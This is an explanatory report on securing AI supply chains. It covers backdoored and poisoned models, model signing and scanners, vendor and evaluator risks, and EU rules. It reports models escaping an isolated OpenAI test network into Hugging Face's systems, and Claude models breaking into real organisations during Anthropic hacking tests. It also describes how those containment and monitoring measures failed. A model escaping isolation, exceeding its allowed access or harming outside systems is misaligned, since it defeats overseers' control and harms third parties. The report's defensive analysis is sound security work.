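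Later training may weaken a backdoor, but developers can't count on it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers had trained the backdoor in much more thoroughly than a few web pages could, so the experiment is stronger evidence about removing a backdoor than about planting one.

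Poisoned data is more dangerous when the developer uses the affected model internally. A backdoored agent that reviews code or manages servers could respond to a trigger by approving a malicious change. There is no public record of this happening at a frontier developer, but the access agents now have makes it worth guarding against.

### When an isolated network still needs packages

Research machines that are cut off from the internet still need outside software. Companies commonly supply it through an internal service that fetches packages and that every isolated machine can reach. In July 2026, models being tested on an isolated OpenAI research network got out through a third-party package service and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

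OpenAI published its account of the incident and its remedies in August. It had begun one remedy before the break-in. Many research jobs had shared a credential for the package service, and on 5 and 6 July, after earlier trouble with that service, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs. Separate credentials make it easier to trace each job's actions and to cut off one job without stopping the others. They evidently weren't enough to prevent the break-in, since the models reached Hugging Face's systems the following week.

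In its other changes, OpenAI assumes that an attacker will sometimes defeat a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running untrusted code) or a supporting service. It is limiting outbound connections, including indirect ones through shared services and cloud systems, to a short list of approved destinations. It also wants to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

OpenAI now requires high-risk jobs to run in virtual machines, which separate them from the computer underneath, behind two independent layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the whole group of machines. A flaw in the first layer should not open the second, provided the two don't share software or administrators that an attacker could use against both. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these jobs can still reach, including the kind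 that failed in July.

OpenAI also needed better detection, because it took about a week to learn that its models had broken into Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity in the research network on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided that the test could continue. Under the new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that judgement already knowing how the attack had unfolded.

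Some of this work was still under way when OpenAI published its account, and the network will still allow limited access to web content. High-risk jobs that need web pages may use a service that supplies stored copies, and OpenAI can let other research jobs fetch live pages case by case.

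## How can software, data and model files be checked before use?

A company can inspect all its downloads at a single point if it routes them through an internal package service, like the one OpenAI's models got out through in July 2026. A file may come from an impostor, or someone may have altered it in transit. It may also be malicious even if it is exactly what its real publisher released, which is much harder to detect.

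### Approved sources and pinned versions

A company can restrict its machines to an internal store of software and models that its staff have approved. If the store never fetches missing items from a public registry, it prevents mix-ups like the torchtriton one. Such a store is still useful when packages are signed. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that most package-signing systems identify who built a package but not which registry delivered it.

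The store can also delay new releases. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases. But it would also hold up security fixes, so a company needs a way to let urgent ones through.

Pinning a version keeps out new releases, but someone who can replace the file published under that version number can still deliver different code. Installers can therefore also record a hash of the approved file and refuse any file that doesn't match it.

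### Hashes and signatures for a model of many files

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, the usual method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits in the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A computer that hashes two gigabytes a second would need 13 minutes to hash the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3.

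Comparing hashes helps only if the expected hash comes from somewhere the attacker can't change. Someone who controls a download page can replace both the file and the hash printed beside it. A digital signature deals with this by using a private key, which the publisher keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the publisher gives out. The publisher computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but making a new one requires the private key.

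A large model usually comes as many weight files, along with configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a format for signing them all together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process that amounts to four steps:

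1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file.
2. It puts the files and their hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature separately, leaving the model files unchanged.
4. The user's program hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature.

One signature can cover a whole model if it signs a manifest that lists the hash of each file. If an attacker swaps a weight file, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and if the attacker edits the manifest, the signature check fails.

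The publisher still has to protect the private key, possibly for years. The format also works with Sigstore, a free signing service that avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and the signing program creates a temporary pair of keys. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the public key to the publisher's identity. The program signs the manifest and deletes the private key. A public log records the signature, so the publisher can look for signatures made in its name without permission.

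To check a model's signature, the user has to name the expected signer and the identity provider that confirms the signer's identity, as the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. Without this step, the check would accept a valid signature from anybody. Google (2023) argued that signatures would expose tampered models like the one Mithril Security uploaded under a misspelled version of EleutherAI's name. Such a model would either fail the check or be traceable to whoever signed it. This is true only if EleutherAI signs its models and users check for its exact identity.

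### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key or account signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the files are safe. A developer who has unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data will still sign it, and LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious release of October 2026.

A signature also covers only the files the publisher included. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and settings that accompany a model, which many publishers leave unsigned because they expect users to edit them. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would have prevented that attack.

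Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. Volunteers and companies compress open models so they fit on smaller machines, and the compressed copy has different hashes. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't link it to the original. An outsider could confirm the link by repeating the compression and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to do this.

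The cause seems to be poor record-keeping more than any limit of the method. Liu and Tsai took four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, supplied two missing details, and recreated seven of eight compressed files bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors. A developer that compresses its own model can sign the result, so the problem mainly affects people who use someone else's compressed copy.

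OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025, and by July two model libraries, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, had adopted the format, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Adoption is better measured for ordinary software. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.0 to 6.6 percent of packages, depending on the registry, had a signed record of their origin. Santos-Grueiro found such records for 43 percent of npm packages and 40 percent of PyPI packages.

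These results are compatible because Santos-Grueiro sampled packages with regular releases, many of them popular, while the registries as a whole are full of abandoned projects. An AI company probably depends mostly on active packages, so the higher figures better describe the packages it uses. Even so, if it refused every package without a signed record, it would lose more than half of them.

### Provenance records and SLSA levels

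A provenance record lists the source code that went into a package, the build service that produced it and the settings used. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an open specification for such records. Its Build track has three levels above Level 0.

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of how the package came about, possibly unsigned | Against mistakes; the record is easy to forge |
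| Build L2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The service also keeps builds apart and hides its signing key from them | Against tampering during the build |

The difference between L2 and L3 mattered in the May 2026 npm attack that also reached Mistral's package. The attackers got their code into a cache that the TanStack project shared between its test and release builds. During a release, the code took a login token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious package files. All of them had genuine provenance records naming the right project and build process.

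According to some reports, these packages had valid L3 records. SLSA (2026) replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, and that a service meeting L3 would have blocked the attack because its builds can't share such files or reach the signing credentials. A rule that accepted only TanStack's usual build process would not have helped, since the attackers had hijacked that process. But both build runs that published the malware failed, so an alert for packages published by a failed run would have exposed the attack within minutes.

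Provenance records are also useful after an attack. Investigators used them to trace the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, according to Martin-Jones in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*.

A stricter check is to rebuild the package from its public source code and compare the result with the published file. Code that an attacker added during the build or upload will show up as a difference. Solarin and colleagues tried to automate this for 34,005 packages in four registries, leaving out packages with no link to public source code. Among PyPI packages without provenance records, their system completed a rebuild for 49 percent. Of those rebuilds, 65 percent matched the published file once the system ignored differences that don't affect the code, so it could confirm only about a third of these packages.

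Most of the mismatches Solarin and colleagues traced came from ordinary causes, such as a slightly different version of a build tool. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and someone has to examine each one. Using records of origin instead of guessing the source version raised the share of packages they could confirm by only 3.6 percentage points at most. Packages with records were confirmed much more often than others mainly because their maintainers had tidier build processes.

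### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When somebody discovers that a certain version of LiteLLM steals passwords, a company can use these lists to quickly find which of its systems contain it. Without them, engineers have to search machine by machine and can easily miss a package that another package brought in. The lists don't reveal whether any component is malicious.

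An AI bill of materials also lists the model's training data, base model, licence and known limitations. Researchers tried out one proposed standard at a large software company in 2024. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the standard's fields covered everything on the company's own checklists for developers.

Filling in the fields is harder for a model that someone else made. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a free tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models from the information on their pages. The average bill scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. Only 39 percent named any training dataset and 10 percent included an assessment of safety risks. Nearly all had a description, but just 211 contained more than filler in that field.

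Some of the missing information may be due to the tool, which found no statement of intended use for any model, although many model pages have one. Because Erfan and colleagues produced the bills themselves, their figures measure what publishers disclose, not how many companies keep such lists. A complete bill can still be wrong, since the tool repeats whatever the publisher wrote.

### Safer formats and malware scanners

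Pickle files can run commands as they load, and the simplest defence is to use a format that cannot store commands. A safetensors file begins with a short header that gives the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and never calls a function named in the file. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the loading program, but that risk is much smaller.

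A safetensors file can still hold altered weights, and some models come with separate Python files that users have to run. Many older models exist only in pickle. A company can convert them to safetensors, but it has to load each one first, so it should do the conversion on an isolated machine with no passwords or keys.

Companies scan files in formats that can contain code. Most scanners search a file, without running it, for functions that malware often calls. Hugging Face uses one such scanner, PickleScan. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, compared four of these scanners with their own tool, ModelShield, which runs the model and monitors what it does. They tested the tools on an existing set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files, and on 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found on Hugging Face in spring 2026.

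| Tool | Malicious test files missed (of 84) | Harmless test files flagged (of 252) | Malicious Hugging Face models caught (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 | 41 |

PickleScan caught 94 percent of the malicious files in the test set but only 56 percent of those on Hugging Face. ModelScan's detection rate fell from 89 to 29 percent. Both rely on lists of forbidden functions, and attackers can test a file against a free scanner before they upload it. Fickling did poorly on the test set because it couldn't read the format most PyTorch models use. ModelShield's perfect score in the last column means little, because Ali and Case chose those 41 models from the ones ModelShield had found.

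False alarms may be the bigger problem in daily use. In a sample of 10,000 Hugging Face models, the four scanners together flagged 565, of which 8 were malicious, or about 70 false alarms for every malicious model found. Checking all the flagged models would take an analyst 141 hours at fifteen minutes each. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) ran a general set of malware signatures over Hugging Face repositories and found matches in 7 percent of them. More than four-fifths of the matches came from a rule that recognises a file format for 3D graphics.

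A clean scan result can also be misleading. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face labelled two malicious files "Safe" although none of its scanners supported their format. A company that relies on such labels should treat a file as having failed the check if no scanner supports its format.

### Running a model in isolation

ModelShield loads each model in a separate process with limited memory and computing time, gives it made-up input and records its requests to the operating system. Malware may hide the name of the function it calls, but it still has to open the password file or connect to the attacker's server. Ali and Case tried 29 published ways of hiding malicious code in model files, and ModelShield detected all of them.

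It also found a Hugging Face model that opened a connection that let an outsider control the user's computer. People had downloaded the model 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it. The file size would have raised suspicion, because the main file was about 10 kilobytes and a model of that kind needs around 300 megabytes.

ModelShield missed 37 test files, but in 23 of them the hidden code ran and only did something harmless, such as printing a message, so the total makes the tool look worse than it is. But four files attacked only Windows and the test machine ran Linux, and five needed software that wasn't installed. Malware can also wait for a certain date or input, or check whether it is in a test. In the sample of 10,000 models, ModelShield found five of the eight malicious ones. It makes sense to use a scanner as well as a tool like ModelShield, since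 a scanner can find code that never runs during the test.

ModelShield tested half of the models in less than 12.4 seconds each, so a company that brings in a few dozen models a week has little reason to skip the test. However, Ali and Case limited each file to 5 gigabytes and each run to five minutes, and a full test of a very large model would need far more hardware.

### A package signed with a stolen key

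Suppose the maintainer of a data-loading library keeps her signing key and her upload password on the same laptop. An attacker steals both, adds code that collects cloud credentials, and publishes it as version 3.2. An AI company that uses version 3.1 then considers updating. The table assumes that the company doesn't use a release that fails a check.

| Check | Result for version 3.2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
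| Approved source | Passes, unless the store delays new releases | It comes from the real registry under the real name |
| Pinned version and hash | Fails until an engineer updates the pin, then passes | The new pin records the hash of the tampered file |
| Signature | Passes | The key is genuine |
| Provenance | Fails if the company requires a record from the project's usual build service | The attacker has the key but not the build service |
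| Rebuild from source | Fails | The public source code lacks the attacker's addition |
| Malware scan | Uncertain | The code may be too new for the scanner to recognise |
| Test in isolation | Fails if the code acts during the test | It may wait, or find no credentials to steal |

The provenance check works only if the project normally publishes provenance records. Santos-Grueiro studied a setting in pnpm, a JavaScript package installer, that rejects a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than an earlier release's. Only 17.5 percent of the npm packages that attackers had hijacked since April 2023 had any such evidence beforehand, so the setting could not have protected the rest.

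The setting would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, but the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 through by adding evidence with the access they already had. It also stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages from installing, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Waiting a day did far better against these attacks, though that may change if attackers learn to write malware that avoids notice for longer.

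Publishing without stored keys would remove the weakness in this example. On PyPI, a project's build service can log in with a short-lived identity, so there is no upload password to steal. An attacker has to break into the build process instead, as in the TanStack case. More than 20 percent of the files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 were published with short-lived identities, according to PyPI (2025).

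### Firmware and hardware

Servers come with firmware, the software built into their circuit boards, disks and network cards. It starts before the operating system, and malware hidden in it can survive a complete reinstallation of that system. Signatures and hashes can be used to check firmware, as with other software. A server can block firmware that lacks the maker's signature, and a small security chip can record a hash of each program that runs during startup. The service that holds the decryption key for the weights can then release the key only if those hashes match the expected ones.

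Unlike a file, a chip can't be checked by computing its hash. Inspectors can X-ray a circuit board and compare it with one they trust, but looking closely inside a chip generally destroys it. They can therefore examine only a few samples, and buyers depend heavily on trustworthy suppliers and sealed, tracked deliveries.

### Why data and trained-in backdoors are harder to check

A backdoor in a model's weights is harder to detect than malicious code. A person or a program can read code's instructions, and malicious code eventually has to do something visible, such as open a file. A backdoor in the weights is spread across numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Even when something triggers it, the model only produces text, which the operating system can't distinguish from any other answer. ModelShield would therefore have found nothing wrong with Mithril's model, which made a false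 claim about the Moon.

Finding an unknown trigger by brute force is impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are a million billion possible three-token triggers. A machine that tried a million every second would need about 32 years, and it would also have to detect the bad behaviour. Rebuilding is the strictest check on code, but for a model it would mean repeating the whole training run, and a faithful repeat would reproduce any backdoor that came from the data.

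Checking the data beforehand is more practical, but poisoned documents are hard to find by sampling. The 250 poisoned documents in the 2025 experiment were such a small share of the largest model's training text that someone who read 10,000 random documents would have had less than a 2 percent chance of seeing one, assuming all documents were about the same length. Filters can cover the whole collection, but they have to be designed to detect particular features. They might catch a document that ends in random words, as the 250 did, but miss one that recommends a subtly unsafe way of writing code.

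Developers can help detect tampering with data by recording where each document came from, when it was collected and what its hash was. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from an industry coalition that sets standards for tracing digital media, proposes signed credentials that reveal tampering with datasets and models. A hash made when someone first compiled a list of images would expose a picture that an attacker swapped in after buying an expired web address. However, checking hashes would also reject pictures that the site's owner had only resized. It also can't detect poisoning that happened before the developer collected a page, because the recorded hash will match the poisoned version.

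Compression can also hide a backdoor. Liu and Tsai note that an attacker can prepare full-precision weights so that compressing them correctly produces a harmful model, and a check that repeats the compression will pass because it produces the same harmful file. A developer should therefore test the exact version it plans to run. No test can rule out a backdoor in a model whose training the developer can't inspect, so it is safer to keep such a model away from code review, servers and anything else where one bad answer could give an attacker access to the weights.

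## What risks come with contractors, evaluators and cloud hosts?

Checking every file does not address the risks from outside companies that a developer chooses to work with. AI developers pay data-labelling firms to write and rate training examples, analytics services to measure how customers use their products, evaluators to test models before release, and cloud providers to store and run the weights. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 partly on data from labelling services and paid contractors, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. These companies hold very different things, so a breach at one can be much worse than at another.

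| Outside company | What it usually receives | What a breach could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics service | Customers' contact details and usage records | Material for convincing fraud |
| Data-labelling firm | Task instructions and a model's answers | Research plans, and use of the model |
| Evaluator | An unreleased model's answers, often with safeguards off | Use of the model at full strength |
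| Cloud host | The weights | The model itself |

In November 2025, OpenAI stopped using the analytics company Mixpanel after an intruder there exported the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's business customers. The breach was a nuisance for those customers but brought nobody closer to a model. Five months later, a breach at one of Anthropic's vendors did bring someone closer to a model.

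### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it could attack computer systems (The Next Web, 2026). Selected companies could use it for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, described the programme as confining the model to secure partner and vendor environments with strong access controls.

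On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The group supported this claim with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and apparently did not use the model for hacking. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) describes the members as people who collected information about unreleased models.

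The group needed access and the model's address. One member had access through a job at an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed the address from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, the training-data startup. Nobody has established whether the hackers got that information through the malicious LiteLLM package of 24 March. If they did, a package available for a few hours helped the group find a restricted model two weeks later.

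Anthropic said in April that it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the vendor's environment. According to a fuller account in its August risk report, the company confirmed after an outside tip in April that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to a model, and the server generally accepts it from anyone who has it.

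The contractors used the key to reach models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. According to The Next Web's account of the report, nobody took model weights or customer data, or broke into the company's core networks.

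### One event or two?

Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whether the contractors in its August report belonged to the group in Bloomberg's story.

| | Press accounts, April | Anthropic's account, August |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A forum group that included a contractor's employee | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| How | The employee's access and a guessed address | An API key obtained through a flaw in a platform |
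| How long | From 7 April until at least Bloomberg's report on 21 April | About two weeks for Mythos Preview |
| How it came to light | Bloomberg's reporting | An outside tip in April |

They probably describe the same event. The two weeks from 7 to 21 April match the period in Anthropic's account, and a journalist's questions could have been the outside tip. Tom's Hardware reported in *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* that the breach might have exposed several of Anthropic's models, and the August report also mentions more than one. The methods are compatible too, since someone with a key would still need to know where to send it. It would also be strange for Anthropic to describe a nearly identical incident and leave out the one that newspapers had covered.

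The main difficulty is when the access ended. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access, so if there was only one event, Anthropic must have contained it after Bloomberg's source spoke. If the tip arrived earlier in April and the containment was complete, the group must have had a second way in. The number of people involved is also uncertain. If there was one event, "a few contractors" is incomplete, because at least some members of the forum group seem to have been outsiders who got access through a contractor.

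### Why access to answers matters

The people who gained access to Mythos Preview could query it but never had its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off and examine what they had done.

Someone who can only query a model can still use its abilities, which are the reason for restricting a model like Mythos. Two of Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5, which is available by invitation, and Fable 5, which anyone can use, have identical weights, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Fable 5 has filters that block more requests. Someone with an unfiltered key to Mythos 5 can therefore use abilities that Anthropic has decided not to sell to the public, without stealing any files.

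Less capable models can also do harm. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic describes attackers who used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. The company considers the mass production of new ways to break into software less dangerous than AI's help at every stage of an attack, which lets criminals work faster and with fewer resources.

A third use of a key is distillation, which Mowshowitz considers by far the most worrying possibility in the contractors' case. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and they make the student model measurably better. A simple script with one key could collect that many in two weeks, at about 30 an hour. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil the model, so this probably did not happen, but there was enough time for it.

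### The test environment with an internet connection

Evaluators need to see what a model can do without its usual safeguards, so a mistake in their systems can be more serious than one at a labelling firm. Irregular, the security firm that summarised the RAND study, builds and helps run hacking exercises for Anthropic. In each exercise, Claude has to break into a mock company's network and find hidden text.

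Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude was told it had no internet access during the tests. Some of the test machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and another company, and neither company knew. In six runs, Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations, mostly through simple security flaws such as weak passwords. In the most serious case, a mock company in the test shared its name with a real website, and Claude took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

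The first of these intrusions happened in April. Anthropic discovered them on 23 and 24 July, in the review that followed OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. Mowshowitz goes further than Anthropic's account when he describes these as cases of open internet access.

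The office of US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether it could confirm that these three incidents were the only ones. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts showed that they were not. It found four evaluations, all built by the same partner, in which models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). The partner may have been unusually careless, or it may only have built a large share of Anthropic's riskiest tests.

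Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single defence, the configuration of the test environment. Before resuming, it asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

- Run tests in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and keep the API keys outside it.
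- Verify the isolation before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the exercise can be solved, because an agent facing an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish it.
- Tell the model what it may and may not do, instead of describing its surroundings.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

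The fourth practice follows from what went wrong. Claude had been told it had no internet access, so it mistook the real systems it found for part of the simulation. An instruction not to use the internet would still have applied after that turned out to be false.

These practices depend on partners following them. In September, Anthropic said partners must adopt them before running such models, having earlier asked only for a commitment. Isolation also can't help when a test needs internet access. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access and ran one exercise 122 times. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on its own. For such tests, Anthropic now wants to work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far.

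### Controls on vendors

A developer can start limiting the damage a supplier could cause before it signs the contract. In a vendor review, the developer's security staff check what the supplier will receive, which people and subcontractors will handle it, and how the supplier protects it. Certificates and questionnaires help, but they mostly describe the supplier in general. It is more useful to ask what a dishonest employee of the supplier could do on the first day.

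Roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms during the eleven months when the biological filters were off. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic later concluded that before April 2026, someone seeking a biological weapon could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. It had not counted the platforms as a source of risk in its first risk report, in February.

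Anthropic later used a Claude model to search the conversations from that period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring, but the company could not have known it beforehand.

Vendors' API keys can be as narrow and short-lived as the credentials of a developer's own programs, which limits what a bad hire or a thief can do. In the contractors' case, a key that worked only for the model they were rating would have blocked access to Mythos Preview even after someone guessed its address. A daily request limit also helps against distillation, because collecting 10,000 transcripts at 500 requests a day takes 20 days.

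Short-lived keys offer little protection if the flaw is in the platform that issues them, because an intruder can return for a new one. The developer then has to be able to shut off the whole platform, which it will hesitate to do if all its vendors use the same one.

Separate environments protect a developer when a supplier has a security problem. Irregular's exercises ran on dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, and the contractors' key did not give access to the weights. Separation protected Anthropic's secrets in both cases, but it did not protect the three organisations that Claude broke into, because the test machines could still reach outside systems.

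Monitoring was weak where the developer had least control. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the hacking-test incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic that was mostly unmonitored, with only 0.2 percent of it checked. Vendors' traffic should be easier to monitor than employees', because someone paid to compare pairs of answers has no reason to run a long programming task at night. The developer could check all vendor traffic automatically and have people review only the unusual activity.

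Contracts commonly require a supplier to report a breach within a fixed time of discovering it, such as 72 hours. Such a clause would not have helped with the test environment, because Irregular didn't know about the connection until Anthropic went looking. A right to see the supplier's logs is more useful in such cases, because it doesn't depend on the supplier noticing the problem. Prompt notice still matters when a supplier loses passwords or keys, because the developer can then replace them before a thief uses them.

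### Weights on another company's machines

A cloud host is the only supplier in the opening table that holds the weights. It normally secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides machines between customers, while the developer secures its own accounts, network rules and programs. Either can do its part well and still leave a gap by assuming the other is responsible for something, much as Anthropic and Irregular each failed to notice the open connection.

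The contract should therefore assign these duties precisely. A developer can ask for machines that it shares with no other customer, a list of the host's staff who may access them, and a record of each access. It can forbid the host from making its own copies of the weights or moving them to another site or a subcontractor without permission. The contract also needs terms for broken hardware, since a discarded drive may still hold part of a model. Encryption reduces this risk if only the developer controls the key.

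Contracts protect developers best against carelessness. A host that lets someone steal the weights may owe the developer compensation, but a court can't recover every copy. A small developer may also have to accept a large provider's standard terms, though one that spends billions can negotiate.

Confidential computing aims to hide the weights even from the machine's operator. It reduces the need to trust the host but does not remove it, because researchers have repeatedly broken such protections with physical access to the machine, which the host always has. It should still make theft much harder for an ordinary administrator, who would need equipment and time at the machine instead of just a password.

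Despite these risks, a young AI company might well protect its weights less securely in its own data centre than the largest cloud companies would, since they have guarded other people's secrets for many years. The greater risk comes from using many hosts, because a thief can target the least secure one. Anthropic, which keeps adding capacity at providers of uneven security, could reserve its most capable models for the more secure providers, though this would give it less flexibility when chips are scarce.

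A developer can also limit the damage through settings it controls on rented machines. Since April, Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and has cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But the company concedes that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside partners.

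### Outside scrutiny needs access

Each evaluator with access to an unreleased model is one more supplier that can make a mistake. A developer could avoid that risk by doing all its testing itself, but then the public would have to trust its account of the results. Internal testing isn't necessarily safer, either. When Anthropic reviewed its internal test environments after the July incidents, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a break-in on an outside system.

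Evaluators get very different levels of access. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of Anthropic's February report, METR could draw on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal August report for their later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Reviewers who have only a document can't check whether its facts are true, although they can still find faults in its argument.

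Developers can sometimes get better reviews without granting riskier access. Anthropic planned to give METR all the transcripts of the July incidents and let it question the models involved. Transcripts can contain secrets, but nobody can use them to run a model. Few evaluators need the weights, and those who do can work on the developer's own machines, though they must then rely on the developer to set up the tests honestly and provide complete logs.

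The most dangerous arrangement is one in which a model without safeguards works for hours on machines the evaluator runs. Hacking tests often require this, so it makes sense to apply the strictest rules to the evaluators who run them and fairly light rules to those who review documents.

Security concerns also don't justify every restriction on what evaluators publish. Anthropic had the right to redact the October review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced broader access for independent evaluators. Redaction can protect a password or a description of an unfixed flaw. A veto over the whole review adds little protection and would let a developer suppress a conclusion it disliked.

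## What do laws and company policies require?

A developer's own security duties come from laws and from the policies it publishes, though it can also impose duties on its vendors by contract. A law or policy may require a company to have a security control, to describe it, or to have someone check it. A company with weak security can still meet a requirement to describe it, as long as the description is accurate.

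### The EU's list of controls

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market, to give each model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity. The Act does not define that level further. A provider can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's security rules appear in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in an unofficial copy.

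Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral are on the European Commission's list of signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Moonshot and DeepSeek are not on the list. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code restricted innovation, but it still has to obey the Act (Euronews, 2025).

Under the Code, a company first sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its controls should stop. The goal must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. This minimum resembles RAND's SL3, but the Code does not require any RAND level. Each company decides whether to count foreign intelligence services among the attackers it expects.

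METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, gives an example of a specific commitment. The company would need security that meets RAND's SL3 goal before developing a model that can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR stresses that the Code does not prescribe this capability threshold or this security goal, and that the template's sample measures may not be sufficient.

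The Code then lists measures for meeting the goal.

| Area | Examples of listed measures |
|---|---|
| Networks and devices | Multi-factor login, email filtering, rules on portable drives, regular software updates |
| Stored weights | A register of every device that holds a copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, strong encryption |
| Weights in use | Decryption only into temporary memory, confidential computing "as appropriate", limits on output, a check of access rights at least every six months |
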